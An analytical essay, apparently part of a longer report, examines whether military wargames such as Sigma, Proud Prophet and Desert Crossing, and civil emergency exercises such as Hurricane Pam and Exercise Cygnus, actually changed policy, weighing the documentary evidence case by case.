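The letter also contains the best evidence that anyone acted on such doubts. Ball wrote that he and Alexis Johnson, a senior diplomat who had played in April, had "considerably slowed down" work on a plan for enlarging the war. But only one of his six questions came from the game. The others were about matters such as South Vietnamese morale and the reaction at the United Nations. Apparently no one answered his question about the game.

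In the autumn Ball set out his whole case in a long memorandum, which the State Department's *Editorial Note* says he sent to Rusk, McNamara and Bundy on 5 October. It compared four options: continuing as before, taking over the war, bombing the North, and working for a political settlement. It quoted the judgement of Robert Johnson's study group that, even in the best circumstances, bombing would probably lead Hanoi only to reduce its support while appearing to end it. Officials did not formally discuss the memorandum until 7 November, after the election, when a working group was already preparing options for military action.

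It is less clear that the games changed the mind of John McCone, the director of the CIA. Schneider and Ganz say that he, like Ball, documented how the games had reduced his confidence in bombing, but McCone's files contain no reaction to Sigma I. A former assistant recalled that he "hated all war games" and went to one session of Sigma II because other senior people would be there. In March 1964, before either game, he doubted that bombing could win the war without a stronger government in Saigon. By late May he was urging that any attack on the North be hard, and in April 1965 he wanted much heavier bombing than Johnson had approved.

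The CIA officers who played are better examples. A week after Sigma I, two of them sent McCone a critique arguing that cutting off the North could not bring victory because the Viet Cong drew most of their strength from the South. They also thought the game had seriously underestimated hostile opinion in America and abroad.

### What the critics got right

LeMay was the angriest critic. On the last day of the April game he charged that somebody had rigged it, and he and others complained that the control team had not given "sufficient weight to airpower". LeMay had an interest in defending airpower, but the objection was reasonable. The control team had no formula for how bombing would affect Hanoi's will, so the game's most important result depended on its opinion.

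The Joint Chiefs could also say that the blue team had tried the wrong kind of bombing. They wanted to hit the North hard and at once, and the historian Mark Moyar told the Hoover Institution panel that the Chiefs expected Hanoi to take small strikes as a sign of weakness. A game in which gradual escalation failed was consistent with their view and arguably supported it. During the war, the Senate Preparedness Investigating Subcommittee's *Air War Against North Vietnam* (1967) made the same complaint, blaming "gradualism" for the poor results. But the heavy attack that the Chiefs wanted might have failed too, because North Vietnam was mostly agricultural and the guerrillas needed few supplies from it, only 15 tons a day by one estimate.

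According to Schneider and Ganz, McNamara thought the games gave too much importance to human emotion and too little to rational calculation of damage. RAND's mathematicians had lost the same argument in the 1950s, and it served McNamara badly because the other side's morale turned out to matter a great deal. Bundy found the results too pessimistic. Several players also rejected the control team's view of how Americans would react. They were right for a while, because the public broadly supported Johnson when he sent combat troops in 1965.

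Officials weighing the games in the autumn of 1964 also had contrary advice from the intelligence agencies, a more established source. On 9 October the agencies judged that gradually increasing air attacks would probably lead Hanoi to suspend its military attacks in the South for a time and renew the insurgency later. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, correctly expecting Hanoi to step up its attacks instead. But an official could reasonably have preferred the agreed estimate to the opinions of a control team.

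The games look better now because we know how the war went. In Sigma II, a player's decision in an invented crisis led to a Marine deployment dated ten days before Marines actually landed at Da Nang on 8 March 1965. Nobody offered that date as a forecast, though accounts of the games often treat it as an astonishing prediction. Another well-known figure, 500,000 American troops, is harder to trace to a particular game. Schneider attributes it to Sigma I-64, but that game covered only a few months of fighting. William Sullivan, a diplomat who played in several Sigma games, remembered one that ended in a fictional 1970 with 500,000 troops and riots against the draft. He dated it to 1963, but the agency cancelled that year's game. The games' general warning of a long and fruitless escalation is well documented even without these figures.

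### Why the warning made so little difference

The dates best support the view that the administration had already committed itself. It had adopted the goal of a non-Communist South Vietnam before Sigma I, and in February Rusk had told officials not to plan for withdrawal. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 2c*, a volume of the Defense Department's secret history of the war, describes the working group that prepared the final options in November 1964. The group dismissed withdrawal almost at once because leaving would have contradicted NSAM 288, and it set aside massive force as too risky and costly. That left intermediate options such as gradual bombing.

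The commitment was to a goal, however, and the means of reaching it remained undecided for months. Schneider argues in the Hoover Institution podcast that the games came too late because McNamara already knew what he wanted. He did want a limited war, but between August and October he resisted the Joint Chiefs' demand for air strikes, saying that stability in the South had to come first. McNaughton's office agreed, as did William Bundy, McGeorge's brother, who was responsible for East Asia at the State Department. McNaughton and William Bundy had both played in the 1964 games. Sigma may have contributed to their caution, though no document connects the two, and the caution did not last.

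The 1964 election explains why Johnson delayed expanding the war better than it explains why he expanded it. Moyar argues that Johnson's main concern that year was to keep Vietnam out of the newspapers until November. On 1 November, after the Viet Cong destroyed five American bombers at Bien Hoa, Rusk cabled that election timing "inevitably" affected the response. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 1* places the start of the air campaign after Johnson's landslide. But the landslide also gave Johnson more freedom to change course, and he used it to expand the war.

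Advisers kept some unwelcome judgements from Johnson. In November, the working group's intelligence panel concluded that bombing would probably not make Hanoi reduce its support for the Viet Cong. When Johnson met his advisers on 19 November, Rusk, McNamara and William Bundy did not mention the panel's doubts, and the group's final report two days later left them out too. The same men could easily have kept a war game's findings from him.

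A full briefing on Sigma might still have changed little, because Johnson already doubted the air campaign. On 30 December 1964 he cabled Taylor, by then ambassador in Saigon: "I have never felt that this war will be won from the air." He added that he was ready to send substantially more American troops. Myers had concluded from Sigma II that several divisions would not be enough either, which could have been new to Johnson and was probably the finding from the games that he most needed to hear.

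In the podcast, Schneider recounts a more cynical explanation from H. R. McMaster, a general and historian of the period. He suspects that McNamara used the games to make the Joint Chiefs feel consulted while he decided without them. The Chiefs were indeed frustrated. The foreword to *The Greene Papers* (Greene, 2015), a collection from the Marine commandant who sat with the Chiefs, says that Johnson and McNamara repeatedly stymied his efforts to advise the president. Greene took long notes on most of the Chiefs' meetings, but the book's index has no entry for Sigma. That suggests the games mattered little to their discussions, though it isn't evidence of McNamara's motive.

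Some officials could also accept the finding and still favour bombing. McNaughton compared the United States to a good doctor with an incurable patient. He thought losing South Vietnam would be acceptable provided that others saw the United States had tried, and had been "bloodied" in the attempt. For anyone who reasoned like this, evidence that bombing would fail was not a reason to oppose it. Others hoped that bombing would at least gain time. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 3* describes "a determined search for forceful military alternatives" as the fear of a Viet Cong victory grew.

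The doubters had no strategy to offer in place of those alternatives. Robert Johnson admitted to Kempster that his group could not suggest any other strategy that might have prevented a Communist victory. He said policymakers felt they had no choice because they expected a negotiated settlement to lead to an early Communist takeover. The blue team in Sigma ended up in the same position. Ball was willing to consider a settlement, which is partly why he could use the game's result when others could not.

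No one had to reply to the findings, either. The agency could circulate reports and show films, but the planners did not have to state which of the control team's assumptions they rejected, or what they expected to happen when Hanoi sent more troops. Requiring this would have forced someone to answer Ball's question in writing. That might not have been enough, since the intelligence panel had a formal place in the working group and its superiors still left out its conclusions. To make a difference, the answer would have had to reach the president together with the objection.

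## Why do armed forces act on some of their games and not others?

Armed forces seem most likely to act on a game when the people who played in it, or ordered it, later hold the relevant command. The Pentagon has no rule requiring sponsors to act on the results, and an officer who takes over a headquarters may never hear which games it has played. Four American cases support this to different degrees: the naval games between the world wars, Proud Prophet in 1983, Desert Crossing in 1999 and the Taiwan games of the 2020s. In each case, the evidence of influence is weaker than the game's reputation suggests.

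### Two decades of war with Japan

Between the world wars, officers at the US Naval War College played hundreds of wargames, most of them against Japan. They moved model ships across a floor marked as a chart, and umpires used gunnery and damage tables to decide which ships were sunk. The Navy's real plan for a war with Japan was called War Plan Orange, after the country's code name. In the early years the college's students and faculty worked on the plan as a staff, according to Appleget and colleagues, and the games continued to inform it after other staffs took over.

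Officers learned mainly how distance would weaken a fleet. Early versions of the plan sent the fleet straight across the Pacific to relieve the Philippines, then an American colony. In the Newport games, fleets that tried this tended to arrive damaged and short of fuel, thousands of miles from a large American dockyard. By the mid-1930s the plan had the Navy capture islands in the Marshalls and Carolines on the way, which meant the garrison in the Philippines could expect no help for a long time, perhaps years.

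The men responsible for the islands resisted that conclusion. Leonard Wood, a former Army chief of staff who governed the Philippines for much of the 1920s, protested against plans that assumed nobody would relieve the garrison, and in 1924 the services put an early naval offensive back into the plan. In 1941 General Douglas MacArthur persuaded the War Department that he could defend the whole archipelago, although earlier plans had called for holding only the entrance to Manila Bay. The garrison surrendered the following spring. Both men were arguing against war plans, so we can infer little from their resistance about what they thought of the games. The Navy also had reasons for caution besides the games. A 1922 treaty barred the United States from strengthening its bases in the western Pacific, which made a quick relief expedition harder.

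Nimitz had studied at the Naval War College, and his strategy in the central Pacific resembled those that officers had explored in games there. But he overstated how well the games had prepared the navy when he said that only the kamikaze attacks came as a surprise. In the first year of the war, Japanese torpedoes with a much longer range than the Americans expected sank ships in night battles, while American torpedoes often failed to explode. The war also opened with a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor, where the defenders had already faced a similar, simulated attack in an exercise.

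In February 1932, during a joint exercise with real ships and aircraft, Admiral Harry Yarnell attacked Pearl Harbor with two carriers. He approached from the north under cover of bad weather, kept radio silence, and launched 152 planes on a Sunday morning against the airfields and the ships at anchor. Appleget and colleagues think the war games at Newport had influenced the navy's exercises in these years. Officers argued fiercely about Yarnell's success, but the defenders of 1941 had not learned from it. The Army was chiefly responsible for protecting the base, so Yarnell's success called for changes in a service other than his own.

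Japanese observers watched the same exercise, and historians credit their reports with influencing a 1936 study at Japan's naval war college, which suggested opening a war with an air attack on Pearl Harbor. From mid-September 1941 the Imperial Navy held tabletop exercises on the attack itself, with players from the commands that would carry it out. The results affected the ships' routes and the decision to use six carriers. These players had a plan to finish within weeks and the authority to change it, much like the officials who rehearsed for Berlin and Ukraine.

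The evidence from Newport best supports the claim that the games educated officers. A generation of officers learned the distances, the islands and the enemy's strength, and some of them later commanded fleets. The evidence that a particular game changed War Plan Orange is weaker, because the games and the plan developed at the same time and often involved the same people.

### Proud Prophet and limited nuclear war

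Half a century later, the secretary of defence, Caspar Weinberger, took part in a game himself. He had already put his position on nuclear strategy in writing in March 1982, when he signed a classified Defense Guidance that embraced "protracted nuclear war", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Protracted Nuclear War*. Two months later President Reagan signed a directive to develop the ability to sustain such a war. Strategists were also promoting demonstration strikes, limited nuclear attacks and attacks on the Soviet leadership.

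Andrew Marshall, who ran the Office of Net Assessment, suggested setting up a group to help Weinberger judge these strategies. It became a small centre at the National Defense University in Washington. Its director, Phillip Karber, brought in Thomas Schelling to help design a game. Schelling told Weinberger that senior leaders were quite unprepared for the decisions the strategies would require.

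Weinberger agreed to play if Karber could keep his part secret, because he worried that fear of embarrassment would distort the players' choices. Each morning Karber telephoned or visited the Pentagon to discuss the crisis with Weinberger and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. More than 200 people took part over seven weeks in mid-1983, playing through twelve simulated days with real, top-secret war plans. (Accounts of Proud Prophet often call it the first game to include a chairman, but two chairmen had played in the Sigma games of 1964.)

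In the scenario, Soviet forces attacked West Germany with conventional, chemical and biological weapons. When the northern part of NATO's line was about to collapse, Weinberger authorised the use of 11 small nuclear artillery shells. The Soviet team responded with nuclear strikes of its own. For a few days both sides kept their strikes near the front, and then they began to hit airfields, bridges and finally cities. Each side used a simulated hotline to explain that its strikes were limited, but neither believed the other. William Langewiesche wrote in the New York Times that the players "had bought in and grown genuinely angry" (quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Nuclear War Games*).

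The hotline messages failed in the game, and real signals have often failed too. Anderson (2022), in *The Value of Nuclear Crisis Simulations*, cites research which found that when the United States and the Soviet Union used real military exercises to signal their nuclear intentions, the other side rarely received the intended message. Players at Camp David in 1961, before Washington and Moscow had a hotline, had also wrongly assumed that their signals would be understood.

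In December 2012 the government released part of its report on Proud Prophet, covering the game's size and aims, the organisations that took part and the red team's strategy. The evidence for Weinberger's secret role and the game's effect on strategy comes mainly from a book that the political scientist Paul Bracken published the same year. Bracken wrote that half a billion people would have died in the nuclear exchanges, a figure that Jones (2026) repeats in drawing lessons from the game for the Army War College. That was roughly the whole population of Europe outside the Soviet Union. Langewiesche writes that the players took care to spare the continental United States and European Russia, and that casualties passed those of the Second World War. Bracken's figure looks too high unless the last days of the game went far beyond the strikes Langewiesche describes.

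According to Bracken, officials lost faith in controlled escalation after the game and abandoned the more aggressive ideas. They turned instead to conventional forces, faster reinforcement of Europe and the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's programme for shooting down missiles. The initiative cannot have come from the game, because Reagan announced it in March 1983, before play began. He had already said publicly in April 1982 that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. In November 1983, NATO's Able Archer exercise appears to have caused fear in Moscow, which gave Washington another reason for restraint.

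Still, Proud Prophet has two advantages over most cases. Weinberger's signature in 1982 shows what he was prepared to endorse before the game, and he learned the finding by playing. He may well have come away less willing to believe in a limited nuclear war. It is less clear that the game changed policy, because Bracken's account appeared almost thirty years later, and a change in the general mood of nuclear policy is much harder to attribute to one game than a change in a particular plan.

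Few games put their findings directly in front of senior decision-makers. Anderson, who was a senior Pentagon policy official from 2018 to 2020, writes that wargames seldom involve senior civilians and that a colonel or an even more junior officer often plays their part. In the defence act for 2022, Congress required the Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs to join Strategic Command's annual nuclear exercises for the next decade. It could only encourage the president's national security adviser to do so. The two officials who must attend still decide for themselves what to do with anything they learn.

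### Desert Crossing

General Anthony Zinni headed US Central Command, the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East. In 1999 he ordered a game, Desert Crossing, to find out what would follow if an American ground campaign brought down Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq. Because he had ordered the game himself, he did not need anyone to bring him the results. The Joint Chiefs were occupied with the air war over Kosovo and had little interest in the question. Zinni brought in players from the civilian and military agencies that would have to pacify and rebuild Iraq, and he gave them specific objectives for both tasks.

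Appleget and colleagues describe several findings. Agencies would have to start planning together for the aftermath before the fighting began. Removing the regime might not make Iraq more stable, since neighbouring states could use the disorder to settle scores or back groups hostile to American aims. The United States would also need to identify Iraqis who could quickly take over government offices when their leaders disappeared. Officials could have started the joint planning and the search for these Iraqis in peacetime.

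Zinni acted on Desert Crossing by telling his command to begin planning with the other agencies, but it had made little progress when he left in 2000. By the time of the invasion in March 2003, almost nobody still at Central Command had played in the game. Zinni has said that he called his old headquarters before the war to recommend Desert Crossing and found that people there had never heard of it.

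Staff turnover explains why Central Command forgot the game, but it doesn't fully explain the planning of 2002 and 2003. Officials in Washington made the most important decisions about the occupation. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, wanted a smaller invasion force than the existing war plan called for and hoped to hand Iraq over quickly. The State Department ran its own large study, the Future of Iraq Project, during 2002. Its organisers were still in their jobs, but it had little effect on the occupation either. If an officer had found the report on Desert Crossing and sent it to Rumsfeld, it would probably have had no more effect.

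Zinni's position had also limited him from the start. The game's main finding was that the plan needed other departments, and while he could order his own staff to write a plan, he couldn't order the State Department to help. Commanders can act much more easily on findings about their own forces.

### Taiwan games in public

Hardly anyone knew about Desert Crossing, but the Taiwan games are hard to miss for anyone who works on defence in Washington. Two think tanks, the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the Center for a New American Security, have published games about a Chinese attack. Players have included members of Congress, former under-secretaries and four-star generals. Schneider and Ganz report that these games found a war with China would be costly, bloody and hard to control, and would run down American stocks of munitions that were already too small. They think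 the White House almost certainly knew about the games, because the Wall Street Journal, Bloomberg and Meet the Press had covered them.

As of September 2024, though, Schneider and Ganz saw almost no effect. The United States had not increased its munitions inventory, sent troops to Taiwan or dropped its deliberate ambiguity about whether it would defend the island. Taiwan had not significantly changed its defence plans. Schneider and Ganz blame entrenched bureaucratic interests in the Pentagon and compare the games' reception with that of Sigma.

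The comparison is a little unfair to the Taiwan games, because missiles take years to build and stocks can stay flat long after officials have decided to buy more. But new orders would not show that the games had worked either, because the war in Ukraine was using up American weapons and would have forced a decision anyway. In December 2022 Congress allowed the Pentagon to sign multi-year contracts for several munitions, in a section of the annual defence act that dealt mainly with Ukraine. The Center for Strategic and International Studies published its best-known Taiwan game a month later, and Gallagher held his game for members of Congress three months after that. Crediting a later purchase to the Taiwan games would require a budget document or an official's testimony that ties the quantity to a game's result.

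Other findings do not lead to a purchase. Lawyers, Guns & Money describes a study in which players fought a war between the United States and China 15 times, to see what made the use of nuclear weapons more likely. Three of the games ended in general nuclear war. The study concluded that American diplomacy mattered much more than nuclear brinkmanship. A navy can't buy more diplomacy, and no single service would be responsible for acting on this finding.

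The armed forces also play classified games about a war in the Pacific, and the claims that these games influence decisions are stronger. Auditors from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, watched one at Newport in May 2022. GAO's *Defense Analysis* (2023) describes a game with more than 200 participants about keeping a scattered fleet supplied under attack. The Navy concluded that some fairly cheap investments would give commanders the most flexibility, and it planned to use the results when deciding how to organise and fund its forces. In 2020 the Marine Corps began a ten-year reorganisation called Force Design 2030, which reduces or eliminates some types of unit. In a 2022 update on the plan, which GAO cites, it wrote that wargames, exercises and other analysis underpin its decisions about what to buy and what to give up.

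These are at least decisions about forces and money, made by a service that controls its own structure. But the Marine Corps explained its own reasons when it had to defend unpopular cuts. Its explanation does not show whether officers chose the cuts because of the games or used the games to support cuts the commandant already wanted.

A set of games about the Baltic states had a clearer link to a budget decision. In 2014 and 2015 RAND ran several games in which Russia attacked Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, and NATO lost quickly every time. RAND then estimated that about seven brigades, three of them heavily armoured, would probably be enough to deter a sudden attack, at a cost of $2.7 billion a year. Within weeks after RAND published its report, Defense Secretary Ash Carter requested $3.4 billion for American forces in Europe. Appleget and colleagues say the games "certainly helped inspire"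 the request.

The published report probably came too late to be the source of Carter's figure, because the Pentagon takes many months to prepare a budget. Officials may have heard the results while the games were under way, so the games could still have influenced it. However, the money went to an existing programme, and the Baltic governments were already pressing for more help. RAND made its finding easy to use by telling officials how many brigades were needed and what they would cost. Washington had already decided to send reinforcements, so if the games had any effect, it was probably on the size of the request.

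### The Pentagon's own diagnosis

In 2015 a Defense Department review concluded that wargame results were "neither shared laterally across the defense enterprise nor up the chain". The services also rarely worked together on their games. A general might therefore not know that another command had already gamed a problem, and a defence secretary might never learn the results.

Robert Work, the deputy secretary who had played in the 20XX games years earlier, set out to fix this. In memoranda of February and May 2015, he called for a revival of wargaming. The department created a classified online repository for summaries and reports, a Wargaming Incentive Fund of $10 million a year, and a group that meets to share news of recent and planned games. The fund pays for games on subjects that matter to senior leaders, usually $200,000 to $500,000 each.

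The revival of wargaming depended a good deal on Work. In *Play On*, published by War on the Rocks in 2016, an election year, the Army analyst Josh Jones warned that the revival might not survive a change of leadership. He did not want wargaming reduced to a couple of paragraphs in a transition book for incoming officials.

The fund and the repository did survive. Colonel Garrett Heath and Oleg Svet, who worked in or with the Joint Staff office that ran them, described their first few years in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. By then the repository had more than 750 entries, including over 100 full reports. More than 800 officials had viewed the entries over 14,000 times, and 73 per cent of the views came from organisations that had not held the game. The fund paid for 54 games between May 2016 and August 2018. Organisers briefed senior leaders on 52 of them, and generals,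 admirals or senior civil servants played in about a third.

These are improvements on what the 2015 review described, but Heath and Svet measured whether people had heard about the games. A briefing is only the second of the four conditions for influence. McGeorge Bundy had more than a briefing on Sigma, since he played in it.

In one example from April 2018, the head of US Transportation Command, which moves American forces and supplies around the world, told Congress in public testimony that his wargame had exposed serious security weaknesses. He said the lessons "drove changes in how we plan" for losses, cyberattacks and mobilisation, among other things. He had ordered the game and had the authority to change the plans. His testimony doesn't show what he would have done without the game, and commanders like to tell Congress that they learn from experience. Even so, it links a game's findings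 to changes more directly than anything known about Desert Crossing, probably because the weaknesses were in his own command.

Heath and Svet also count it as a success that 92 per cent of the funded games matched the priorities in the National Defense Strategy of January 2018, such as China and Russia. Some of the games took place before that strategy existed, so the match partly reflects what Pentagon officials were already worried about. Funding games that follow leaders' priorities makes leaders more likely to listen, but it also makes it harder to pay for a game on a subject they are neglecting. In 1999 few people in Washington wanted to hear about governing Iraq after Saddam Hussein, and Zinni could hold Desert Crossing only because he had a command of his own.

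GAO's auditors were less impressed by the repository. The Joint Staff officials who managed it told the auditors it was incomplete, because only games paid for by the incentive fund had to go in. Several officials in the services had never heard of it, and others thought nobody maintained it any more. Some declined to add their games because so few other people did. The Army, the Navy, the National Reconnaissance Office (which runs the country's spy satellites) and another part of the Joint Staff had built or were building separate systems that did not regularly exchange data. An officer planning a game on Iraq, for example, still could not search everything the department had learned.

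Senior officers may also ignore a game because they know who paid for it and distrust the results. Officials told the auditors that organisers who work under a sponsor may avoid findings that would embarrass it, and that contractors have a financial reason to please whoever might hire them again. One command suspected that an aerospace company had used a wargame to promote equipment it was selling. Staff at the Naval War College and the Marine Corps' wargaming laboratory said they could resist such pressure because they were outside their sponsors' chain of command.

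Officials also told GAO that it is difficult to link any one wargame to a specific policy, because a good game belongs to a series and is used alongside exercises, computer models and other research. They did not want anyone to justify a major decision with a single game. This is a fair objection to judging games one at a time, and Newport is the best evidence for it, since officers there learned by repeating games over many years. But an institution learns from a series only if the people running the later games can find the earlier ones, which the naval officers of the 1930s had in one building.

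GAO made ten recommendations in April 2023, and the Pentagon agreed with all of them. Five were for the whole department and included setting common standards for recording and sharing wargame data, choosing an organisation to keep a master calendar of games, and requiring everyone to report their plans to it. In the other five, GAO asked each service to consider standard training and qualifications for the people who run games and play the enemy.

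GAO has since closed three of its ten recommendations, all on training, after the Navy, the Air Force and the Space Force set standards for their own staff. The Army said its plans depended on extra money. All five department-wide recommendations were still open in December 2025. The Pentagon had commissioned a study on managing the data and postponed the calendar until it had the results, but by then it had not told GAO what had become of the study. More recently, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation used *Midway to Milliseconds* to ask the department to centralise its wargame database and start measuring whether games are effective.

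## Why were some civil emergency exercises followed by repairs and others not?

Exercises held before Hurricane Katrina, the run on Northern Rock and Covid-19 exposed many of the faults that later did harm. Officials mostly accepted the findings. Whether repairs followed depended on who had the money and authority to finish them, and on whether that person would face consequences for delay. The consequences were usually minor, so other work took priority and the disaster struck before the repairs were finished. American nuclear power plants are an exception, because an operator that leaves a serious fault uncorrected can lose permission to run its reactor.

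### Hurricane Pam and the missing buses

Much of New Orleans lies below sea level, and its levees can trap floodwater inside the city. In August 2000 Louisiana asked the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to fund a plan for a catastrophic hurricane there. FEMA did not respond at the time, according to *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the Senate's report on Katrina. The project stalled repeatedly until March 2004, when money became available, which the state had to spend by the end of September. The contractor, IEM, later told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that it won the job on 24 May and met officials within 18 hours.

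The exercise ran from 16 to 23 July 2004, with more than 300 people from 15 federal agencies, 20 state agencies, 13 parishes (Louisiana's counties) and five volunteer organisations. In the scenario, a slow hurricane flooded the city, killed 67,000 people and left at least 200,000 needing evacuation. Exercises normally test a plan that has already been written, but the planners had so little time that they used this one to write the plan. Two weeks later, IEM had a 120-page draft.

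Some parts of the plan were much further along than others when Katrina struck in August 2005. Participants had worked on search and rescue and on temporary medical care in July 2004, and responders used both parts in the real flood. Rescuers took people to high ground, and others were supposed to move them from there to medical staging areas. But the transport workshop did not take place until late July 2005. Its participants wanted 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in place 50 hours before a hurricane arrived, and reported that transport planning was less than 10 per cent complete. New Orleans had reserved buses but lacked drivers. IEM delivered a draft transport plan on 27 August, two days before landfall. No level of government had arranged the buses, and many rescued people waited for days on dry ground without food or water.

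The Senate chapter concludes that officials did too little with Pam's recommendations. It does not count how many they had carried out, probably because Pam produced draft plans and not a numbered list. According to PBS (2006), a House report of April 2006 also found that officials had not fully applied Pam's lessons.

The Senate investigators put much of the blame on funding. Officials had cut pre-landfall evacuation from the exercise to save money, partly because existing plans covered it. FEMA then postponed a follow-up session in September 2004 because it could not find $15,000 for travel. Senator Susan Collins complained that "delay followed delay" (Government Executive, *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill*, 2006). FEMA had also moved staff to homeland security work, and PBS reports that only two of more than 200 homeland security exercises in 2004 were about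 hurricanes.

But FEMA spent over $1.5 million in total on the project, and the investigators pointed out that Louisiana could have paid the travel costs itself. Such small costs could hold up the work because no senior official was accountable for finishing it. Eric Tolbert, who ran FEMA's response division, told the investigators, "I was under no pressure to continue with it". By his account, support improved only after FEMA's director returned from Asia, where he had seen the damage from the December 2004 tsunami.

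### Rehearsing a bank failure

The National Audit Office's *The Nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009) describes a government framework that divided responsibility for dealing with a failing British bank in the 2000s between the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority, which supervised banks. In 2004 the three institutions rehearsed a crisis at a major financial institution that was running out of cash. The exercise report noted that they had hardly begun to think about what to do if such a bank became insolvent and threatened others, according to an account of the audit on Alex Masterley's blog (2009).

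Calculated Risk's *U.K.: FSA Aware of Northern Rock Risks in 2004* (2009) quotes a Financial Times report that the exercise identified Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that later failed, as the weak link in the system and showed that trouble there could spread to HBOS, then the country's largest mortgage lender. According to Dollars & Sense's *Failed Stress Tests...in 2004*, spokespeople for the regulators replied that the exercise was meant to find weak regulatory practices, not to predict which bank would fail. That is a fair answer to anyone who treats the scenario as a forecast, but it does not excuse the regulators for having no way to deal with an insolvent bank, which is the type of weakness they said they were looking for.

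When depositors queued outside Northern Rock's branches in September 2007, Britain still had no special legal procedure for taking over a failing bank, and its deposit insurance fully covered only the first £2,000 of a customer's savings. Parliament passed an emergency law in February 2008 and a permanent one a year later. No count of completed recommendations exists for these exercises, but this legislation, the most important repair, came after the run. Edward Leigh, who chaired the parliamentary committee that examined the case, said in The Independent's *MPs attack Treasury's Northern Rock failings over Rock* that the weakness was evident in 2004 "but nothing much was done".

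According to the Financial Times, regulators did not act partly because they found it hard to call Northern Rock's business too risky while banks like it were profitable and growing. Closing the legal gap required a new law, which only ministers could give priority in Parliament. In 2004 they had little reason to do so, because Britain had not seen a run on a large bank since the nineteenth century.

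### Cygnus and its 22 lessons

Exercise Cygnus, held over three days in October 2016, is the best documented of these cases. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) describes four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee, set in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic. In the scenario, the disease would infect up to half the population and kill 200,000 to 400,000 people. More than 950 people took part, from 13 government departments, the health service, local emergency bodies and six prisons. The organisers concluded that Britain's plans and capability could not cope with a severe pandemic. They found, among other things, that hospitals, social care and mortuaries had no way to expand quickly, and they listed 22 lessons.

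A government table from June 2020 listed 14 of the 22 lessons as still incomplete. Scotland did better, with eight incomplete when the pandemic began. The finished work included some planning for excess deaths and a draft law on pandemic influenza, which ministers used as the starting point for the Coronavirus Act of 2020. Surge plans for health and social care remained unfinished. Officials could draft a law largely by themselves, but enlarging social care required money, staff, and help from councils and private care homes.

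The government did set up a system to act on the lessons of Cygnus. In February 2017 a ministerial committee discussed pandemic influenza and asked for a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, led by officials from the Cabinet Office and the Department of Health. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, nobody at that meeting mentioned the exercise's main conclusion, and the committee never met again. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the Inquiry that he had been reassured to hear there was "a resourced structure to make it happen".

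Several witnesses blamed the delay on Operation Yellowhammer, the planning for leaving the European Union without a deal, which took staff away from pandemic work. This explains part of the delay, but the official in charge of civil emergencies had warned in August 2017 that the programme lacked resources, and by April 2018 its deadline had slipped by a year. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the board would have missed its deadline even without Yellowhammer. Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister at the time, argued that the Brexit planning had also helped, because the government hired about 15,000 people whom it could move to the pandemic response.

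The UK Covid-19 Inquiry also cites bureaucracy, frequent changes of staff and, more tentatively, secrecy as causes. Officials wrote long documents about problems they had not solved, and the same issues had come up repeatedly in exercises since 2003. Secrecy mattered because local bodies would have had to do much of the work. Only eight of the 42 local resilience forums, which coordinate emergency services and councils, took part in Cygnus. The association representing councils obtained the report in 2020 as a result of legal proceedings.

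Implementing all 22 lessons from Cygnus would still have left a large gap in preparation. The exercise began after influenza had spread everywhere, so the players never tried to stop it, and no British exercise before Covid-19 rehearsed mass testing or lockdowns. The Department of Health had started work on East Asian quarantine methods but paused it to free staff for other tasks.

### What the 2025 exercise has changed

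The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years. It also wanted governments to publish a report within three months of each civil emergency exercise and an action plan within six. Exercise Pegasus was the first big test of these recommendations. On three days in September and October 2025, thousands of participants faced a new enterovirus from a fictional island, according to a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025). They had to respond to its emergence and try to contain it, stages that Exercise Cygnus had skipped. The UK government's *Introduction and principles (UK wide)* (2026) explains that the organisers deliberately avoided repeating an earlier pandemic.

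In March 2026 the UK government published its *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, which replaced the 2011 influenza strategy that the old board had failed to update. The part for England (UK government, 2026) lists what officials learned from Pegasus. Local organisations in particular needed to know more clearly who would make which decisions, and departments needed to agree on which workers should get protective equipment first when it runs short. In response, the Cabinet Office is to revise its central guide to running a pandemic response, and the health department is to test its plans for distributing equipment at least once a year.

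Most of these are still promises. The health department has until March 2027 to finish a draft law covering all types of pandemic, but the only deadline for many of the other actions is 2030. The strategy is weak evidence that Pegasus had influence, because the government had already promised the Inquiry that it would write one. The revised guide is better evidence, because the strategy links it to a gap that the exercise revealed.

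Publication has also been slower than the Inquiry wanted. In January 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the exercise's final phase, on recovery, would take place that summer and that the full report would appear in the winter (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The government can argue that the exercise ends only with that phase, but councils will still wait more than a year for the full findings from the first three days.

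### Crimson Contagion

The American government held its last large pandemic exercise so soon before Covid-19 that it had little time for repairs. The Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion in stages from January to August 2019. The main session, from 13 to 16 August, involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and dozens of hospitals. In the scenario, tourists brought a new influenza from China to Chicago, and it infected 110 million Americans and killed 586,000.

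A draft report dated October 2019 found that federal agencies were unsure which of them was in charge, that existing law did not provide enough money for the response, and that the country could not make enough masks and other supplies. The report was not public until the New York Times published it in March 2020. There seems to be no official count of the corrective actions the department completed. White House officials later pointed to an executive order on influenza vaccines. President Trump signed it in September 2019, only five weeks after the main session, so officials had probably started preparing it before then.

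Five months passed between the main session and the first confirmed American case of Covid-19. That was too little time to build a mask industry, but the government could have settled who would lead the response. It was still changing this in March 2020, when FEMA took over coordination from the health department. The United States has held no inquiry with the powers of Britain's, so we know much less about why officials hadn't settled it earlier.

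### How much did Dark Winter change?

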